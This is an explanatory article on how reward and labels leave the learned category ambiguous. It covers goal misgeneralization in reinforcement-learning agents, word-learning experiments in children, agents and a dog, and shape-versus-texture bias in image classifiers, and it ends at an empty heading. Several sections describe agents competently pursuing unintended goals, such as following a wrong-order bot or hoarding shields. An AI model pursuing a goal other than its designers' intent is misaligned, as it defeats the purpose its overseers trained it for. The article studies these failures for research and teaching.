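# Which category does a reward pick out? How trained agents decide what kind of thing they were rewarded for

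## Why one reward fits many categories

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. A scoring rule gives each outcome of the agent's actions a number, the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more common. People who write a scoring rule usually have a category in mind, such as coins or ripe fruit. But the objects that earn the reward nearly always share several properties, and any of those properties could end up guiding the agent when it meets something new. The same ambiguity arises when a child learns a word from a few examples, or when someone trains an animal with food.

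In a simple farming game, an agent earns one point for touching ripe wheat, a carrot or a pumpkin, and nothing for touching grass, stones or water. With enough practice, it goes straight from one rewarded plant to the next. Whoever set up the scoring would probably say that the agent has learned to collect crops. The three plants are also all yellow or orange, all grow in rows, and are all harvestable, meaning here that gathering them yields something usable. Each of these descriptions defines a candidate category, which is a set of objects that includes everything rewarded in training and nothing that went unrewarded.

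Four new objects distinguish the candidate categories: unripe green wheat in a neighbor's field, a patch of wild blackberries in a hedge, lumps of rust-orange iron ore that the agent can mine on a hillside, and a row of yellow plastic wheat planted by the gate as decoration.

| New object | Crops | Harvestable things | Yellow-orange things | Things in rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe wheat | yes | no | no | yes |
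| Wild blackberries | no | yes | no | no |
| Iron ore | no | yes | yes | no |
| Plastic wheat | no | no | yes | yes |

The extension of a category is all the objects it covers, seen or unseen. Each column shows how one category extends to the four new objects, and no two columns match. These four columns are among 2⁴ = 16 possible extensions, because each new object can fall inside or outside the category independently of the others. With twenty new objects there would be more than a million. Most of the sixteen have no name in English. One covers blackberries and plastic wheat but neither of the other two. Another covers none of the four, so an agent with that category would collect only ripe wheat, carrots and pumpkins. On the original farm, all sixteen lead to the same behavior and the same score.

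*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this in general form. Suppose the designer's goal and another goal have exactly the same best policies in every training situation, and the training procedure may return any capable agent that does best in those situations. Then it may return an agent that pursues the other goal. If the two goals diverge enough in some new situation, that agent will do badly there by the designer's standard.

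### How a reward changes a network

A policy is the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. Here it is usually a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are more or less random, and so is the behavior. The agent makes a run through the farm while the training program records what it observed, what it did and what it scored. The program then changes the weights a little and sends the agent out again. In its simplest form the change follows a rule known as the policy gradient:

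θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for all the weights together, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, R for the reward that followed, and α for a small step size. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is a direction: the change of weights that raises the log probability of that action fastest. A large reward therefore moves the weights a long way towards repeating the action, a reward of zero leaves them where they were, and a negative one moves them away. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of course slides, boils this down to "do more of the good stuff, less of the bad stuff". In practice the program averages over many runs, and even then, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, any one batch can miss the true gradient.

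The reward R enters the rule as a single number, with no label for "crop" or "orange", and the network usually does not receive it as an input. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* emphasizes this point, arguing that the training program uses reward from outside the network to select weights, and that the common picture of a dog working for biscuits is misleading.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this family of methods under the name REINFORCE, and the simplest network in that paper is small enough to work through by hand. It can consist of one unit, which multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability p of acting. If y is 1 when the unit acts and 0 when it does not, each weight changes by

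Δw = α · r · (y − p) · x

In this example, the unit has four inputs, one for each column of the table, and the action is touching whatever lies ahead. With all weights at zero, p is 0.5. The agent comes to ripe wheat, so all four inputs are 1, and it happens to touch the wheat and scores a point. If α is 0.1, every weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.05, so being a crop gets the same credit as being yellow-orange. On the next touch, p is about 0.55 and each weight gains 0.045. The increases keep shrinking as p approaches 1, so learning nearly stops once the agent touches ripe wheat reliably, with the four weights still equal.

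If the color input is 2 instead of 1, perhaps because color is easy to read off the screen, each update adds twice as much to the color weight as to the others. By the time this agent touches ripe wheat 99 times in 100, it would touch plastic wheat about 96 times in 100 and unripe wheat about 79 times. With four equal inputs, both figures would be 91. The farmer gave both agents the same rewards, and they differ only in how they encode what they see.

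The one-unit network's learning rule credits every property that is active at the time, in proportion to how active it is. At the first touch every weight was zero, so no property influenced the choice, yet all four gained weight. Reward therefore doesn't always strengthen the considerations that led to the action. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* first described reward that way, but its author withdrew the claim in November 2022 as "not true in general". *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) models its maze agents similarly, crediting all the features of the rewarded object, weighted by salience. A deep network builds its own features during training instead of relying on four given inputs, so it has more ways to fit the same rewards.

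Credit also spreads across time, because the simplest version of the method reinforces every action in a run in proportion to the run's total reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An agent that walks along a furrow, turns left and touches a carrot becomes more likely to do all three. Refinements count only the rewards that come after an action, which removes some of the noise, but the walk and the touch still get the same score.

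### What settles the choice

When the training data fit several candidate categories, the one an agent learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning whatever makes it prefer one category to another. The strong color input was one such bias, and others come from the network's architecture, the training algorithm and what the network learned before. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to settle on substitutes for the intended goal that use simpler features or that are met more often along the way. For example, an agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level kept running right after the coin had moved.

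Chance also plays a part. A random seed is a number that sets the random elements of a training run, such as the initial weights. In the one-unit network with equal inputs, every update adds the same amount to all four weights, so if the row weight starts out ahead of the others, it stays ahead by the same margin. Two agents with different seeds can have identical training scores but different extensions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of the weights do equally well in training but differ on the test, and inductive bias and random effects together determine which one training produces. A single agent is therefore weak evidence about a training method, while a preference that recurs across many seeds points to an inductive bias.

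The farm is an example of ambiguous training, in which two or more features always occur together in the rewarded object. To find out which of these features an agent has learned, an experimenter needs a cue-conflict test, which separates them. For example, the experimenter could place green wheat on the left and yellow plastic on the right, then record where the agent goes. Such a test is necessarily out of distribution, meaning outside the range of situations that occurred in training. Brown and Young note that the training objective does not constrain what agents do in their own tests, which offer new pairs of objects.

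The obvious remedy is to include the conflicts in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much of this is needed. It calls a training situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the true one. These situations provide no signal against the substitute, however many the agent sees. Distinguishing situations do, but a few may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one field in a hundred contains plastic wheat or unripe wheat. An agent that goes purely by color loses at most 0.01 of its average score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce that agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and it doesn't account for inductive bias.

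Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training target prevents this misgeneralization. An adversary repeatedly chooses the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which are the ones where color and crop don't match. The guarantee holds for situations the adversary can construct, provided the rewards in them are correct. In their experiments, existing methods of this type misgeneralized less than ordinary training did, though some still failed.

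Shah and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's training included evidence of which objects earned reward, but that evidence wasn't enough. The agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing a point each time it collides with one of the monsters chasing it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points themselves. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though only apples had earned it points in training. A second agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had experienced grids with no monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

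### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended, even though the training reward was correct. If the farmer meant crops, an agent that walks past green wheat, steers round a pond and touches the plastic is an example. Shah and colleagues require that the agent could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, and that its behavior there fits some other goal. They do not require the network to represent that goal or desire it.

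A misspecified reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralization. If the farmer had used a color sensor to award the points, plastic wheat would have scored as well as real wheat, and an agent that collected it would have been doing exactly what the reward encouraged. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by applying the training reward to the unwanted behavior, which scores high if the reward was misspecified and low if the goal misgeneralized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system.

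Losing competence also differs from competently pursuing a wrong goal, and Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order alongside a bot that knew the order. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skillfully followed that bot around the obstacles and did far worse than random movement. It kept following as its rewards went negative, even though its inputs included its past rewards. Better skills would help the agent cope with the upside-down view, but they may do harm when it is following the wrong bot, because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, an agent that plans more competently towards a wrong goal gets further with it.

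Langosco and colleagues draw the distinction by calculating whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed behavior with no goal behind it. They call it goal misgeneralization when the agent earns low reward and the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a policy that walked to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

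None of these definitions predicts which category an agent will learn. Shah and colleagues say so explicitly, and add that they built many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples reveal little about how often misgeneralization happens. The definitions also depend on the word "intended". Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They call this misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines". Rewarding the agent for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine whether it was meant to collect lines, just as the farmer's points don't determine whether plastic wheat counts.

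Three questions apply to any learner with an ambiguous training history, including every case below. What did the training reward? What did the learner choose when the cues conflicted? What would people have chosen, given the same examples? The last question needs separate evidence from experiments on people, since a designer's view of the right answer may differ from most people's.

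## The word "dax" taught by reward: shape and color in a simulated agent and in children

Someone who is shown an unfamiliar object and told it is a dax has to work out which other objects the word covers, which puts them in much the same position as the agent on the farm. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested how two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults do this. Their dax was a U-shaped piece of wood about 5 cm wide, and it stayed in view throughout. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012), which later adapted the experiment for a border collie, describes the other objects. Some had the same shape but were larger, some had a cloth or sponge surface instead of a wooden one, and some had a different shape. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the researcher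 either held up one object and asked whether it was a dax, or held up two and asked which of them was.

Children and adults usually accepted an object of the same shape even if its size or texture had changed, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of research on it in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* and judge the effect robust, although they concede that the first experiment was small and its statistical tests weak by today's standards.

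### An agent that learns words by bumping into things

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind adapted the test for a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated 3D room. Each episode began with the agent at one end of the room, two rotating objects at the other, and a one-word instruction such as "pencil" or "blue". The agent earned 10 points for bumping into the object that fitted the word and lost 10 for bumping into the other one. If it touched neither within 100 steps, it scored zero.

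At every step the agent receives the word and an 84-by-84-pixel RGB image. A convolutional network, which detects small local patterns and combines them into larger ones, encodes the image. A lookup table turns the word into a list of numbers. The next layer combines the two encodings and passes the result to a memory that carries information from step to step. One output uses the memory's state to give probabilities for eight movements, and another uses it to estimate the reward still to come. Training uses a policy gradient method that compares each outcome with this estimate.

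Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) built a similar agent earlier, in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*. With reward alone, it learned no words in millions of episodes, until they added other training tasks such as predicting the next image. The newer agent did learn its vocabulary from reward, slowly at first and then much faster.

Most training words were unambiguous because the targets for a color word varied in shape and the targets for a shape word varied in color. But "dax" always meant a black pencil, and the agent saw no other black objects or pencils during training. The rewards were therefore equally consistent with "dax" meaning pencil, black or black pencil. In the cue-conflict test, the agent received the word "dax" and had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. Blue things and forks were new to it, so it had never been rewarded or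 punished for choosing either. Hill and colleagues switched learning off during the tests and averaged the score over 1,000 episodes, counting +10 for each choice of the shape match and −10 for each choice of the color match.

Three agents learned different vocabularies. The one that learned eight color words and no shape words developed a strong color bias. The one that learned eight of each also chose by color. Only the third, which learned twenty shape words and no color words, preferred the blue pencil. All three had been rewarded for "dax" with the same black pencil, so the other words in training changed what "dax" covered.

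The third vocabulary has more shape words than the second and no color words. Without an agent that learned eight shape words alone, or twenty shape words alongside eight color words, we can't tell how much each change contributed. Hill and colleagues also plotted only the best five of sixteen training runs, so the full spread between runs is unknown. And a choice between two objects can't show whether the agent learned the narrowest category. If an agent had learned that "dax" means black pencils only, neither test object would qualify, and its choice would show only which partial match it preferred.

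The experiments with children and the agent are less alike than their shared use of "dax" suggests. The objects in the 1988 study with children varied in size and texture, not color. The children also heard the new name only once before the test, according to van der Zee and colleagues, whereas the agent learned "dax" through repeated reward.

### Pixels and vocabulary

Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent with the balanced vocabulary relied on color because color is directly present in its input. A single pixel carries a color, but the network has to assemble a shape from many pixels. When both kinds of word are rewarded equally, the agent may earn reward sooner by specializing in color. Results from a modified agent give this some support. In that agent, the instruction word determined how much weight each layer of the visual network received, and color words drew on the lower layers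 while shape words drew more on the higher ones.

This conclusion seemed to conflict with *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which had found a shape bias in convolutional networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. Ritter and colleagues showed a network a new object and two possible matches, and recorded which match had the more similar encoding. In one set, the new object was a silver tuning fork, the color match was a silver guitar capo and the shape match was a black tuning fork. The shape match had the more similar encoding 97% of the time for everyday objects like these, and 68% of the time for photographs of objects from earlier experiments with children.

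Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since ImageNet has far more categories defined by shape than by color. Ritter and colleagues attributed the bias partly to the labels and partly to the architecture, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears. Their experiments used different networks, training methods and images, so comparing them directly gives only weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from within Hill's experiment, where changing only the vocabulary, with the same architecture, reversed the preference. Neither experiment tested shape against texture, which networks trained on ImageNet often favor.

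Ritter and colleagues also trained fifteen copies of their network that differed only in the random seed. All reached nearly the same classification accuracy, but their shape bias on the psychologists' photographs varied, with an average of 63% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy, and it fluctuated considerably during training. Ritter and colleagues warn anyone building a fruit classifier on such a network to be careful, because color often matters more than shape for telling fruits apart.

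*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) measures how much experience a network needs to acquire a shape bias. The simplest network in the paper has 60 inputs, 20 each for an object's shape, color and texture. When asked to match an object before training, it chose among the three about equally, picking the match in shape 35% of the time, in color 33% and in texture 32%. Feinman and Lake then taught it names that depended only on shape, with color and texture assigned at random. They tested it on an object whose shape, color and texture were new, so it could pass only if it had learned something about names in general. After training on twelve objects, three from each of four categories, it chose the shape match 80% of the time.

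A small convolutional network that took images as input needed more examples. Feinman and Lake counted 70% shape choices as a substantial bias, and the network reached 75% after six examples of each of eight categories, or 48 images. When the names followed color instead, it reached 73% color choices after three examples of each of two categories, or 6 images. This difference fits the idea that color is easier to extract from pixels. But the untrained network's preference depends on how the images encode texture. When Feinman and Lake drew texture into the ordinary color channels, the network favored shape before any training, so they supplied texture in a separate channel.

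Their networks also had an easier problem than Hill's agent did with "dax". Objects with the same name varied in color and texture, so the training data gave evidence that the name didn't depend on either. By contrast, the rewards for "dax" never separated color from shape.

### Where children's shape bias comes from

Hill's agent started with no knowledge of words and acquired a shape bias from its vocabulary. Children could acquire one the same way, since many of their early nouns, such as "cup" and "ball", name things of similar shape. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested this by giving toddlers extra practice with such names. Once a week for seven weeks, eight 17-month-olds played with pairs of objects that shared a made-up name and a shape but differed in color and texture. The four names included "dax". Afterwards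 the children heard a new name for a new object and chose among three others that matched it in shape, color or texture. They picked the shape match 70% of the time, while eight children without the practice picked it 34% of the time, which is about chance.

In a second experiment, eight children repeated the training and chose shape on 65% of the new trials. Another eight played with the same pairs but never heard names for them, and chose shape 32% of the time. For a third group, the experimenters rearranged the objects so that two names followed color and two followed texture, and these children chose shape 34% of the time. The groups were small, but the pattern is hard to explain without learning. The children needed both the names and their consistent link with shape to choose shape more often.

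Evidence from ordinary development supports this too. Kucker and colleagues report that the number of words a child produces predicts the shape bias better than age does. But knowing many words may not be enough to produce the bias. Gable, the border collie in van der Zee's experiment, reliably knew 43 toys by name. After ten minutes' practice with a "dax", he chose the dax-sized object in all ten trials that offered a larger alternative, whatever its shape or texture. After 39 days with the word, he tended to choose by texture. Van der Zee and colleagues attribute the difference between Gable and people to the evolution of human vision. But each name Gable knew belonged to a single toy, so the names had given him no evidence about what objects with the same name have in common.

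Other psychologists think the bias is partly conceptual, in that children use shape because they believe it indicates what kind of thing an object is. Diesendruck and Bloom tested this in *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* Three-year-olds went by shape both when they extended a new name and when the experimenter asked for an object of the same kind without naming anything. The second result would be surprising if naming had merely trained children to attend to shape when they hear a new name. However, *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* cites experiments in which young children did not show the same bias when asked to find one that matches. The word "kind" may therefore prompt children much as a name does.

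Studies of younger infants provide another argument for the conceptual view. *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds’ Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task* summarizes experiments in which infants of 13 to 16 months used similarity in shape to guess an object's hidden properties, even when the objects had no shared name. These infants were younger than the untrained toddlers who failed to extend names by shape in Smith's experiments. So naming may draw on an existing expectation about shape instead of creating one. Smith and colleagues left open whether their training built on an existing ability to represent shape or helped create it.

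Children also use shape selectively. Kucker and colleagues describe how English-speaking children extend a name for a solid object to others of the same shape, but shift towards matching by material when they hear "some dax" for a non-solid substance. This behavior would fit a child who already distinguishes objects from substances, or one who has learned how English uses words like "cup" and "sand". Training can produce a similar division, as it did in a simple network by Colunga and Smith that Feinman and Lake cite.

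The simulated agent removes one argument for an innate shape bias, that a general-purpose learner could not acquire it. It cannot show how children acquire theirs, and it cannot distinguish a habit of attention from a belief about kinds, because both would lead to the same choices in the test. Both accounts could be right, since a child might form the belief by learning names.

### Newer models and new words

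Some networks learn many nouns without forming a general rule about shape. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes small language models trained on synthetic text. An overhypothesis is a rule about categories in general, for example that things with the same name share a shape. The models scored 50 to 52% on new nouns, no better than guessing, and further tests indicated that they had matched sentence patterns to features without forming the rule. Feinman and Lake's network generalized to new objects after twelve examples, but unlike these models, it received shape as a separate input.

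Much larger models that take both images and text tend to favor shape. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, showed three such models a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked for the name of a yellow cube. The models received no reward and their weights did not change, so their answers depended on what they had learned before. In this task they favored shape more when they saw photographs than when they read descriptions. Photographs should have pushed them towards color if direct access to color in the pixels still dominated. With descriptions, the models leaned towards whichever property came first in the sentence.

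Allen and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about a single category, which can detect a narrow one. After reading descriptions of three objects with the same shape and color, GPT-4o and Claude rejected new objects that matched only in shape or only in color. In their answers, the word covered something like green cubes, a kind of category that Hill's two-object test could not detect.

People and models can both give shape the most weight and still differ on how much an object can change before it loses its name. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave made-up names to 90 familiar, hybrid and invented objects, then altered each picture in steps. Thirty people and five vision-language models rated from 1 to 7 whether the altered object could keep its name. Both groups gave the lowest ratings to changes that added parts, removed parts or deformed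 the shape. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average ratings had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. As the changes accumulated, people also became much stricter about invented objects than familiar ones, but the models treated the two about the same. One model, Qwen2-VL, was also shown pairs of entirely different objects, and in 30% of cases it gave a 6, meaning that both could have the same name.

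## Shape, texture and the easier cue in image classifiers

Image classifiers learn from labels instead of rewards, but the labels are ambiguous in the same way as the rewards for "dax" were. Nearly every photograph labeled "cat" shows both a cat's outline and its fur, so the labels fit a category of cat-shaped things as well as a category of things covered in cat fur. Researchers control both the images and the labels, so much of the evidence on why networks learn one cue over another comes from classifiers.

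### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. One of their images has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Nearly all the remaining probability went to the indri, a kind of lemur, and the black swan, with almost none for cats.

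The full test had 1,280 such images, made from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures in sixteen categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so each network could recognize the object and the texture separately. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of sixteen icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

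The shape-bias score counts the answers that match the shape, S, and the answers that match the texture, T:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

People scored 0.96 and ResNet-50 scored 0.22. The other three networks, which are also old designs by now, scored between 0.17 and 0.43.

Much of the difference came from the training images. Texture alone is often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of them. To remove this cue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but made texture useless for predicting the label. The same ResNet-50 architecture, trained on the repainted pictures, scored 0.81. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, against 76% for the standard network, though a version trained on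 both sets and then tuned on ordinary photographs did slightly better than the standard one. As with Hill's word-learning agents, changing the training data was enough to reverse the preference.

### Reaching the human range

A network's shape bias can now match people's. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that start out blurred, faint and weakly colored, then gradually sharpen, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. With 1.5 million training images, a ResNet-50 trained normally had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63%. One version of the developmental training reached a shape bias of 0.70 and raised accuracy to 65%. A balanced version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The version that prioritized shape reached 0.90, inside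 the human range of roughly 0.90 to 0.97. Most of these figures come from one training run per version.

Lu and colleagues tried the parts of the diet separately. Low contrast sensitivity at the start of training accounted for most of the effect, giving 0.73 by itself, while blur alone gave 0.41. In their explanation, strong contrasts mostly mark the outlines of objects and faint ones carry texture, so a network that misses the faint contrasts early on has to begin with shape. When they shuffled the same images out of developmental order, the network made fewer shape choices.

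The network with the 0.90 score beat every other model in Lu and colleagues' comparison, including large models that handle both images and text. They also tested some of these vision-language models on simple shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. Although the prompt asked for the shape, Gemini 2.0 Flash named it in 21% of images, ChatGPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%. Their own shape-first network, trained on ImageNet, identified it in 36%. These percentages measure recognition of hidden shapes, which is different from the shape-bias score. The figures for the three vision-language models describe the models of early 2025, which have since had several generations of successors.

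### What the score leaves out

Suppose a classifier sees 200 cue-conflict images and gives 60 answers that match the shape, 90 that match the texture and 50 that match neither. Its shape bias is 60 / (60 + 90) = 0.40. The 50 other answers don't count, so a much worse classifier with 6 shape answers, 9 texture answers and 185 others would also get 0.40. The score can therefore rise because a network gets better at recognizing shapes or because it gets worse at recognizing textures.

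Answers that match neither cue are common. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose from all the labels they had learned. On average, the networks picked the shape label for 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture label for 21%, so about 75% of answers matched neither. When the same networks could choose only from a short list of labels, as in the usual procedure, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. If these averages were one classifier's results, its shape bias would be 0.16 with all the labels and 0.40 with the short list.

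Style transfer also spreads the texture across the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat, while the cat's outline occupies only part of the image. Tartaglini and colleagues (2022) showed images of this kind to networks that had already been trained. As they faded the background texture, the networks increasingly classified by shape. Some of the texture bias that researchers had measured was therefore a response to how much texture the images contained.

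The test may also have nudged people in the opposite direction, toward shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes. Someone unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" had just seen a cat's outline in the image and then saw another among the icons.

A network can have a high shape-bias score without taking in an object's overall form. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 networks with visual anagrams, in which the same sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly, so it can't succeed by recognizing the pieces, and random guessing among the nine categories succeeds about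 once in 81 attempts. ResNet-50 solved 17% of the pairs. A transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly, solved 24% after ordinary training with labels. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that had learned from images paired with text, solved 78%, even though the two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Training on repainted pictures greatly raised the shape-bias score but barely improved performance on the anagrams.

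Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, that measures the two cues separately. It has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For each image, a network ranks all its labels. The correct label scores 1 point if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. The average score over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Its texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, which is almost evenly balanced, and 0.77 on the older images.

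Kim and colleagues reported sensitivity to shape and texture separately and found that adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny, deliberately harmful changes in an image, did not increase sensitivity to either. On the older images, this method had misleadingly seemed to increase shape preference more than methods designed to teach shape. Their benchmark also gave a consistent shape preference for three versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained on two billion captioned images, where the older images had shown no clear pattern.

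People agree much more about the new images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, 88 participants scored 0.80 when naming the new textures and 0.29 when naming the textures in the older images. But the new images no longer put shape and texture in conflict. A network might recognize clocks by their outlines and strawberries by their surfaces, and still call a clock with strawberry skin a strawberry. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each cue, but not which one it will follow when they conflict.

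### Preferring a cue and relying on it

An agent on the farm might choose yellow plastic over green wheat and still find ripe wheat without trouble on a black-and-white screen. It would prefer color when color and shape conflict, but it wouldn't need color to do its job. Burgert and colleagues argue that researchers have often confused preferring a cue with relying on it, and that a network can follow one cue over another because it is more conspicuous, even if the network could do without it.

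Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers rely on each cue by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. To reduce texture, they applied a smoothing filter that kept most edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid destroyed the overall arrangement, and a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local parts such as an ear or a wheel. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with smoothed texture and 83% with the coarse grid, but only 28% with the fine grid. Twenty people doing the same task kept 76% with the fine grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends on local shape. They attribute this largely to how it was trained, because a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62% with the fine grid.

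The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion because, by their own measurements, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture in place, whereas the fine grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that used texture heavily could have relied on the remaining half. Still, the result rules out the simplest reading of the 2018 experiment, that such networks use texture and little else.

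In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) applied both kinds of test to one set of networks. An event camera records changes in brightness, so it picks up moving edges more reliably than surfaces. The researchers trained an ordinary image network to imitate the answers of a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet. In the cue-conflict test, the new network chose by shape more often, closer to the human rate, but its accuracy on normal photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Kihara and colleagues cite Burgert and describe this result only as a change in preference. But shuffling the squares of an image also reduced the new network's accuracy more than the original's, which is evidence that the new network relied more on shape.

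The conflict test is the more direct of the two tests of which category a learner has picked out, because what the category includes depends on how the learner classifies objects with mismatched cues. The test is fair only if the images don't favor either cue, and Tartaglini's faded backgrounds show how easily they can.

### Predictivity and availability

Two quantities help explain why a network relies on one cue over another. The predictivity of a feature is the share of training examples in which it matches the label, so a color that matches in 80 images out of 100 has a predictivity of 0.8. Its availability is how easily a given network can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term availability because predictivity alone often failed to explain which features networks used.

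Hermann and colleagues created artificial examples that each carried two hidden numbers, and the sign of each number usually matched the label. Multiplying one number by a large factor before feeding it to the network made it more available without changing its predictivity, or how well it predicted the label. When both numbers had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favored the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could favor it even when it was the less predictive of the two. The best possible classifier also makes some use of a weaker cue, so the researchers counted only how much more the networks relied on the amplified number than that classifier did. This excess grew as they added layers to the network.

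In an image version of the experiment, the colors of a circle and a square each indicated the class, and the researchers varied the sizes of the two objects. A ResNet-18 relied on the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the class better. Size may explain why classifiers so often rely on texture and background in photographs, since these cover more pixels than an object's outline.

Purely linear networks showed little of this bias. In the farm example, a one-unit network gave extra weight to a strong color input, and no example could correct the imbalance because all the properties of ripe wheat occurred together. In these artificial data, however, the two numbers sometimes disagreed, and a linear network could learn from those cases how much weight to give each.

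To use availability to explain which cue a network learns, researchers need to estimate it before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this by showing colored, textured shapes to networks with random weights and training a simple linear readout to identify each property from the networks' internal activity. Color was the easiest to read out, then shape, then texture. They next trained networks on images in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks encoded color more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training.

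Training also weakened the losing cue in one of their networks, where the readout recovered shape less accurately after training with redundant color than it had from random weights. The order of the cues depends on the images as well as the network. Shape beat texture here, but texture beat shape in the ImageNet networks of 2018.

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether ease could outweigh accuracy by switching from pictures to strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each string contained an easy cue, which a single layer could extract. The second half contained a hard cue, which required comparing inputs, such as checking whether exactly one of two was on, and so needed at least one intermediate layer. The hard cue always had a predictivity of 0.9. The network used the hard cue when the easy one was close to useless, but preferred the easy cue by the time its predictivity reached 0.8,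 even though the easy cue was wrong twice as often.

### Ignoring everything but the simplest cue

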